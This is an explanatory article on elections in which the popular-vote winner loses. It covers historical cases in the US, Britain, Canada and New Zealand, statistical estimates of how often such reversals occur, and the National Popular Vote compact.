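| US 1876 | Tilden, 4.29 | Hayes, 4.03 | 3.1 points | 185–184 |
| US 1888 | Cleveland, 5.53 | Harrison, 5.44 | 0.8 | 233–168 |
| Britain 1951 | Labour, 13.95 | Conservatives, 13.72 | 0.8 | 321–295 |
| Britain, February 1974 | Conservatives, 11.87 | Labour, 11.65 | 1.0 | 301–297 |
| New Zealand 1978 | Labour, 0.691 | National, 0.681 | 0.7 | 51–40 |
| Canada 1979 | Liberals, 4.60 | Progressive Conservatives, 4.11 | 5.6 | 136–114 |
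| New Zealand 1981 | Labour, 0.703 | National, 0.699 | 0.3 | 47–43 |
| US 2000 | Gore, 51.00 | Bush, 50.46 | 0.5 | 271–266 |
| US 2016 | Clinton, 65.85 | Trump, 62.98 | 2.2 | 304–227 |
| Canada 2019 | Conservatives, 6.24 | Liberals, 6.02 | 1.8 | 157–121 |
| Canada 2021 | Conservatives, 5.75 | Liberals, 5.56 | 1.7 | 160–119 |

(In 2016 seven electors broke their pledges. The states' results alone would have given 306–232.)

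Canada in 1979 is the only case with a popular-vote margin well above three points. The Liberals won 67 of Quebec's 75 seats with about 62% of the vote there, so they had many more votes in the province than they needed to win those seats. In 2019 the Conservatives had the same problem in the west, including Alberta, where they took 69% of the vote.

The parliamentary cases are less clear-cut than the American ones. In all three Canadian elections and the British election of February 1974, the party with the most seats fell short of a majority, so who governed also depended on the smaller parties. Edward Heath, the Conservative prime minister, spent several days seeking a deal with the Liberals before he resigned. In New Zealand, the National Party won a majority of seats in both elections. New Zealanders voted in 1993 to replace the system with a proportional one.

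Canada had one more such result after the Second World War, in 1957. Since 1945, it has happened in two of Britain's 22 general elections, four of Canada's 26 and two of the 17 that New Zealand held under the old system. That is 8 of 65 elections, or 12%.

Whether the 1960 US presidential election was reversed depends on how Alabama's Democratic votes are counted. Kennedy, who won the election, leads Nixon by about 113,000 votes in the usual count, but trails him by about 58,000 if we credit Kennedy with only part of Alabama's Democratic vote. Elections to the US House of Representatives can also be reversed. In 2012, Democratic candidates received about 1.4 million more votes than Republicans, but Republicans won 234 seats to 201.

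In the latest national elections in the three countries that still vote this way, the side with the most votes won. Trump won the 2024 US election with 77.3 million votes to Kamala Harris's 75.0 million, a margin of 1.5 points, and Labour won the most votes and seats in Britain that year. In Canada in 2025, the Liberals beat the Conservatives by 43.8% to 41.3% of the vote and by 169 seats to 144.

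### Four in forty-nine, or four in thirteen

Miller counts four reversals in the 49 US presidential elections from 1828 to 2020, or 8.2%. Four of the 13 elections with a popular-vote margin of three points or less were reversals, or 30.8%. Including the 2024 election, the figures are four in 50 and four in 14.

The second figure is very uncertain. With four reversals in 13 elections, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 9% to 61%. The figure also depends on the cut-off. Tilden's margin in 1876 was 3.05 points on the vote totals in the table, so that election is in the group only because its margin was rounded. Without it, the count would be three reversals in 12 elections.

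All four reversals favoured the Republicans, but this is weaker evidence of a lasting advantage than it looks. The reversals happened in two periods of close elections, 1876 to 1888 and 2000 to 2020. The Republicans won the popular vote only once in each period, in 1880 and 2004, so those were the only two elections in these periods that the Democrats could have won with fewer votes.

### Measuring the reversal interval

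State results show how close an election came to being a reversal, while vote totals show only whether it was one. For each US election, Miller calculates how many electoral votes a candidate would have won at every possible level of national support, assuming that support shifts by the same number of percentage points in every state.

In 1988 Dukakis had 46.10% of the two-party vote and carried states with 112 electoral votes. The calculation starts from there:

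1. His narrowest win was in Washington, with 50.81%. If his support had fallen by more than 0.81 points everywhere, he would have lost its 10 electoral votes.
2. His narrowest loss was in Illinois, where he had 48.95%. A rise of just over 1.05 points would have won him its 24 electoral votes, for a total of 136.
3. Further rises bring in the other states one at a time, until the total passes half of 538.

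Michigan, where he had 46.02%, was the state that would have given him a majority. He needed another 3.98 points to carry it, which would have brought his national share to 50.08%. With a national share between 50% and 50.08%, he would have won the popular vote and lost the election. The reversal interval was therefore 0.08 points wide, the difference between his national share and his share in Michigan.

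In 2016 the interval was 1.53 points wide, almost 20 times as much. Clinton's 51.11% of the two-party vote was well inside it. Each point of vote share above 50% adds two points to the lead, so on the 2016 pattern a Democrat needed to lead the popular vote by about three points to win.

Applying the same method to the official results of other recent elections shows how quickly the interval can change:

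| Election | State that decided the majority | Democratic share there | Democratic share nationally | Share Democrats needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Michigan | 46.0% | 46.1% | 50.1% |
| 2012 | Colorado | 52.7% | 52.0% | 49.2% |
| 2016 | Wisconsin | 49.6% | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| 2020 | Wisconsin | 50.3% | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| 2024 | Pennsylvania | 49.1% | 49.2% | 50.1% |

In 2012 Barack Obama could have won with slightly less than half of the two-party vote. In 2016 the Democrats needed a clear lead, and in 2020 an even larger one. (The upper end of the 2020 interval, a Democratic share between about 51.7% and 52.0%, would have produced a 269–269 tie.) By 2024 the Republican advantage had almost disappeared. Trump's national share was about three points higher than in 2020, but his share in Pennsylvania rose by only half as much.

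Miller finds that the intervals were about one point wide on average from 1876 to the middle of the twentieth century, and 14 of 16 favoured the Republicans. From 1952 to 2012 they averaged about 0.6 points, and 9 of 15 favoured the Democrats. In the two-candidate version of the 1860 election, the interval was about 12 points wide.

A wide interval matters only if the popular vote falls inside it. In 1940 the interval was 1.51 points wide, nearly the same as in 2016, but Franklin Roosevelt won the popular vote by about ten points. The 1940 pattern is also hard to describe as biased towards one party. At most levels of support, the Democrats would have won more electoral votes than the Republicans would have with the same share, but the Republicans had the advantage near 50%, where an advantage can change the winner.

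Uniform swing also ignores the possibility that states move separately. In 2024 the interval was only about 0.1 points wide, and it favoured the Republicans. But if about 115,000 Trump voters in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania had chosen Harris, she would have won by 270 electoral votes to 268 while losing the popular vote by about two million. Miller simulates small movements of this kind by adding an independent random change, with a standard deviation of one point, to each state's vote share. In 64,000 simulated elections, only about a dozen states ever change winner.

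### The chance before the votes are counted

The reversal interval describes the pattern of an election that has already taken place. To estimate how likely a reversal was beforehand, Geruso and colleagues model the other ways in which each state might have voted. In their model, a party's share in a state is the sum of four parts:

state's usual level + national shock + shared shocks + state shock

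The shared shocks, which only some versions include, link states in the same part of the country or with similar proportions of non-white residents or college graduates. All the shocks average zero.

They fit the model to past state results, then draw a set of shocks and calculate every state's vote. Adding up the votes gives the popular-vote winner, and applying the Electoral College's rules gives the president. They repeat this 100,000 times for each version of the model.

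They study three periods separately because the parties and their regional support changed so much between them. The first runs from 1836 to 1852, when the Democrats faced the Whigs, the second from 1872 to 1888, and the third from 1988 to 2016. One version of the analysis starts the third period in 1964. They leave the early twentieth century out of the main analysis because its many landslides contain little information about close elections.

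About 40% of simulated elections with a popular-vote margin of less than one point are reversals, as are about 30% of those with a margin of less than two points. At 2016 turnout, one point is about 1.3 million votes. The 2022 journal version also gives the 40% figure and describes it as remarkably stable across the three periods.

Actual elections are consistent with this estimate but too few to confirm it. Six of the 48 elections from 1828 to 2016 had popular-vote margins under one percentage point, and two of those six were reversals, or three if we count 1960.

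The chance of a reversal falls gradually as the popular-vote margin grows. In the baseline model for 1988 to 2016, a Democrat who leads by three points still loses 16% of the time. With the actual 2016 differences between states, a Democrat with that lead would have narrowly lost. This result comes from Miller's method, which takes those differences as known, while the baseline model's simulations average over many patterns that might have occurred.

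### Correlation between states

Nobody knows exactly how closely the states' votes move together, and eight elections are too few to determine this. Geruso and colleagues therefore compare many assumptions. Some versions draw shocks from a bell curve, and some use distributions in which large shocks are more common. Others pick each state's result from a real election instead of using a formula, so a simulated election might combine Ohio's vote in 1992 with Florida's in 2004.

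The correlation between two states' results depends heavily on the assumptions. In the baseline model, only the national shock links the states, and the correlation is about 0.31 for any pair. Adding other shared shocks raises it to 0.59 for Massachusetts and Connecticut but lowers it to 0.24 for Massachusetts and Oklahoma. If each state's result comes from an independently chosen election, all the correlations are zero.

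The next table shows how often elections are close in several versions of the model for the modern period.

| How the states are linked | Margin under 1 point | Margin under 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| National shock only | 13% | 26% |
| National and shared shocks, with more large shocks | 12% | 24% |
| Each state's result from an independently chosen election | 22% | 45% |
| The same, but with half the weight on one common election | 17% | 33% |
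| National shock only, using elections since 1964 | 7% | 14% |

The share of elections with a popular-vote margin within one percentage point varies by a factor of three, but the chance of a reversal in such an election stays near 40%. The simple model with a national swing predicted the same pattern.

If 30% of elections within two points are reversals, these elections alone add about 4 percentage points to the overall chance of a reversal in the table's last row and more than 13 in the third row.

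Geruso and colleagues also choose the sizes of the national, regional and state shocks themselves, in about 300 combinations. Across these, the standard deviation of the national vote share ranges from 0.53 to 7.16 points. For the modern period, the chance of a reversal in an election within two points is at least 30% in every combination.

This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 300 separate studies would be, because all the versions use the same Electoral College and the same election results to estimate each state's usual level. An error in those levels would affect every version. The changes since 2012 suggest that a party's usual advantage can shift within a few years, although the state shocks allow for some of that shift.

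A better test is to leave out the elections that were reversals and check whether the estimated chance of a reversal is still high. Models fitted without data from 2000, and given only the Democrat's 50.3% share of that year's two-party vote, estimate that a reversal was more likely than not. Versions that omit both 2000 and 2016 still put the chance in close elections near 40%. The high estimates therefore do not come simply from including those two elections.

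At the historical rate of 8%, someone who votes in 15 presidential elections has about a 71% chance of seeing at least one reversed. Geruso and colleagues consider at least one reversal in a voter's lifetime nearly certain if elections stay as close as they were in the 30 years to 2016.

### Which party benefits

In the modern models, Republicans win between 69% and 93% of reversals. This is because they are more likely than Democrats to win after narrowly losing the popular vote, and because they have narrowly lost it more often.

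Estimates of the share of each party's victories that are reversals vary more across models, from 28% to 71% for Republicans and from 3% to 14% for Democrats. Geruso and colleagues attribute the difference between the parties to where their votes are. In the modern period, Democrats have tended to win large states by wide margins and lose them by narrow ones.

For 1872 to 1888, their models suggest that reversals favoured the Democrats, although both actual reversals went to the Republicans. This seems to conflict with Miller's finding that the intervals from 1876 onwards nearly always favoured the Republicans. The difference may be because the simulations include 1872, when Ulysses Grant won by about 12 points and carried several southern states. Including that election raises the Republicans' usual support and gives the Democrats a larger number of narrow popular-vote defeats that could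 become Electoral College victories.

### Changing how states count

Geruso and colleagues also apply different rules to the same simulated votes. If each state loses the two electoral votes it has for its senators, Wyoming and the District of Columbia each fall from three to one. In the baseline model, this change lowers the chance of a reversal in an election decided by one point or less from 43% to only 42%.

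The change mostly affects which party benefits from reversals. Republicans win fewer elections in which they narrowly lose the popular vote, and Democrats win more, so the total number of reversals stays nearly the same.

Dividing each state's electoral votes in proportion to its popular vote helps more. A candidate with 49.99% in a state with 25 electoral votes would get 12 of them instead of none. Reversals become much rarer overall because they are confined to a narrower range of popular-vote margins, though they remain common within that range. Combining this rule with removing the Senate-based votes makes a Democrat who narrowly loses the popular vote more likely to win.

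Some reversals remain because a state cannot divide an electoral vote. Multiplying the number of electors by 100 reduces this rounding problem and makes reversals rarer still, but the electoral and popular results still sometimes differ. The last cause is that turnout varies between states. In 2016, votes cast ranged from about 26% of the census population in Nevada to 53% in Maine. In 1852, the range was from 5% in Alabama, where slaves counted towards the state's electoral votes, to 63% in California.

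Miller calculates that dividing each state's electoral votes in exact proportion between the two main parties would have given Clinton about 272.4 electoral votes in 2016, just over half. The same rule would have strongly favoured the Democrats from 1880 to 1956, because it would have removed the distribution effects that hurt them while keeping the apportionment effects that helped them.

### The National Popular Vote compact

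States can also prevent reversals without a constitutional amendment. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which dates from 2006, each member state would give all its electoral votes to the candidate with the most votes nationwide, regardless of its own result. The agreement takes effect only when its members hold at least 270 electoral votes, enough to decide the election.

By November 2026, 18 states and the District of Columbia had joined the compact. Together they have 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the 270 needed for it to take effect, according to National Popular Vote (2026), the organisation that promotes it. All 18 states have Democratic governments (PBS News, *Farewell to the electoral college?*, 2026), and Republicans have opposed the compact almost unanimously over the past decade.

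The midterm elections that month made it easier for the compact to gain the electoral votes it still needed. Democrats won control of both legislative chambers and the governor's office in Pennsylvania (19 electoral votes), Michigan (15), Arizona (11), Wisconsin (10) and Nevada (6). The compact could reach 270 if Pennsylvania, Michigan and any two of the other three joined. Gooding (2026), in *Blue tsunami may have outsized 2028 impact as left eyes Electoral College*, reports that it could then decide the 2028 election.

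Several obstacles remain. All five states were battlegrounds in 2024, and they would lose the attention they now get from candidates by joining. The statistician Nate Silver argued in 2014 that swing states were unlikely to join. The compact must also be in force by 20 July of an election year to apply to that election. Wolf (2026), in *How Tuesday’s elections could lead to the president getting elected by popular vote*, cautions that the compact might not take effect immediately even if it reaches 270 electoral votes in 2027.

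Lawyers disagree about whether the compact needs the consent of Congress. It could also lapse after taking effect, if a member withdrew or a new census reduced its members' electoral votes below 270. While it was in effect, the candidate with the most votes would win, even with less than half of them.

### Would people have voted the same way?

Under the existing rules, candidates try to win states or constituencies, and they would campaign differently if only the national total mattered. Trump made this argument after the 2016 election, saying that he would have campaigned in New York, Florida and California. On this view, the popular vote does not show who would have won a direct election.

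The present rules affect campaigns. FairVote, an organisation that promotes electoral reform, found that the 2004 presidential candidates devoted three quarters of their late-campaign resources to five states, while 18 states had no visits or television advertising. The rules may also affect turnout. In the same election, about 64% of eligible voters under 30 voted in the ten closest states, compared with 48% elsewhere. The states also differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much of that gap the campaigns caused.

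The objection applies to the claim that the popular-vote winner would have won under a direct vote, but it doesn't affect whether an election was a reversal, which depends only on the votes cast. Geruso and colleagues accept that it also applies to their own analysis of rule changes, which holds the votes fixed and so cannot predict what a reform would do.

We can at least work out how large the effect would have to be. Suppose a direct vote had brought in new voters equal to a fraction g of the two-party vote, and nobody else had changed their vote. To overturn a popular margin of m points, the new voters would have had to favour the candidate with fewer votes by more than m/g points. The table gives the share of new voters that this candidate would have needed.

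| Election | With 5% more voters | With 10% more voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1876 | 80.5% | 65.3% |
| 1888 | 58.3% | 54.1% |
| 2000 | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| 2016 | 72.3% | 61.1% |

The objection is therefore strong for 2000, when a modest Republican lead among new voters would have put Bush ahead. It is weaker for 2016, when Trump would have needed a very lopsided group of new voters. A direct vote would give both parties' supporters in safe states a new reason to turn out, and their votes would partly cancel out. Patrick Rosenstiel, a consultant to the compact's campaign whom Gooding quotes, mentions Republicans in Minnesota and Democrats in Oklahoma.

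Campaigns can change minds as well as turnout, and each voter who switches sides moves the margin by two votes. The popular vote would have had a different winner if about 0.3% of two-party voters had switched from the winner to the loser in 2000, or about 1.1% in 2016.

The figures for 1876 are less reliable because violence and fraud distorted the vote in several southern states and kept many Black Republicans from voting. A special commission awarded all 20 disputed electoral votes to Hayes. A fair election could have had a different popular-vote winner.

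In Britain's 1951 election, four Ulster Unionists, who sat with the Conservatives in Parliament, ran unopposed, so their supporters cast no votes. Contests in those seats could have removed much of Labour's national lead of 231,000 votes.
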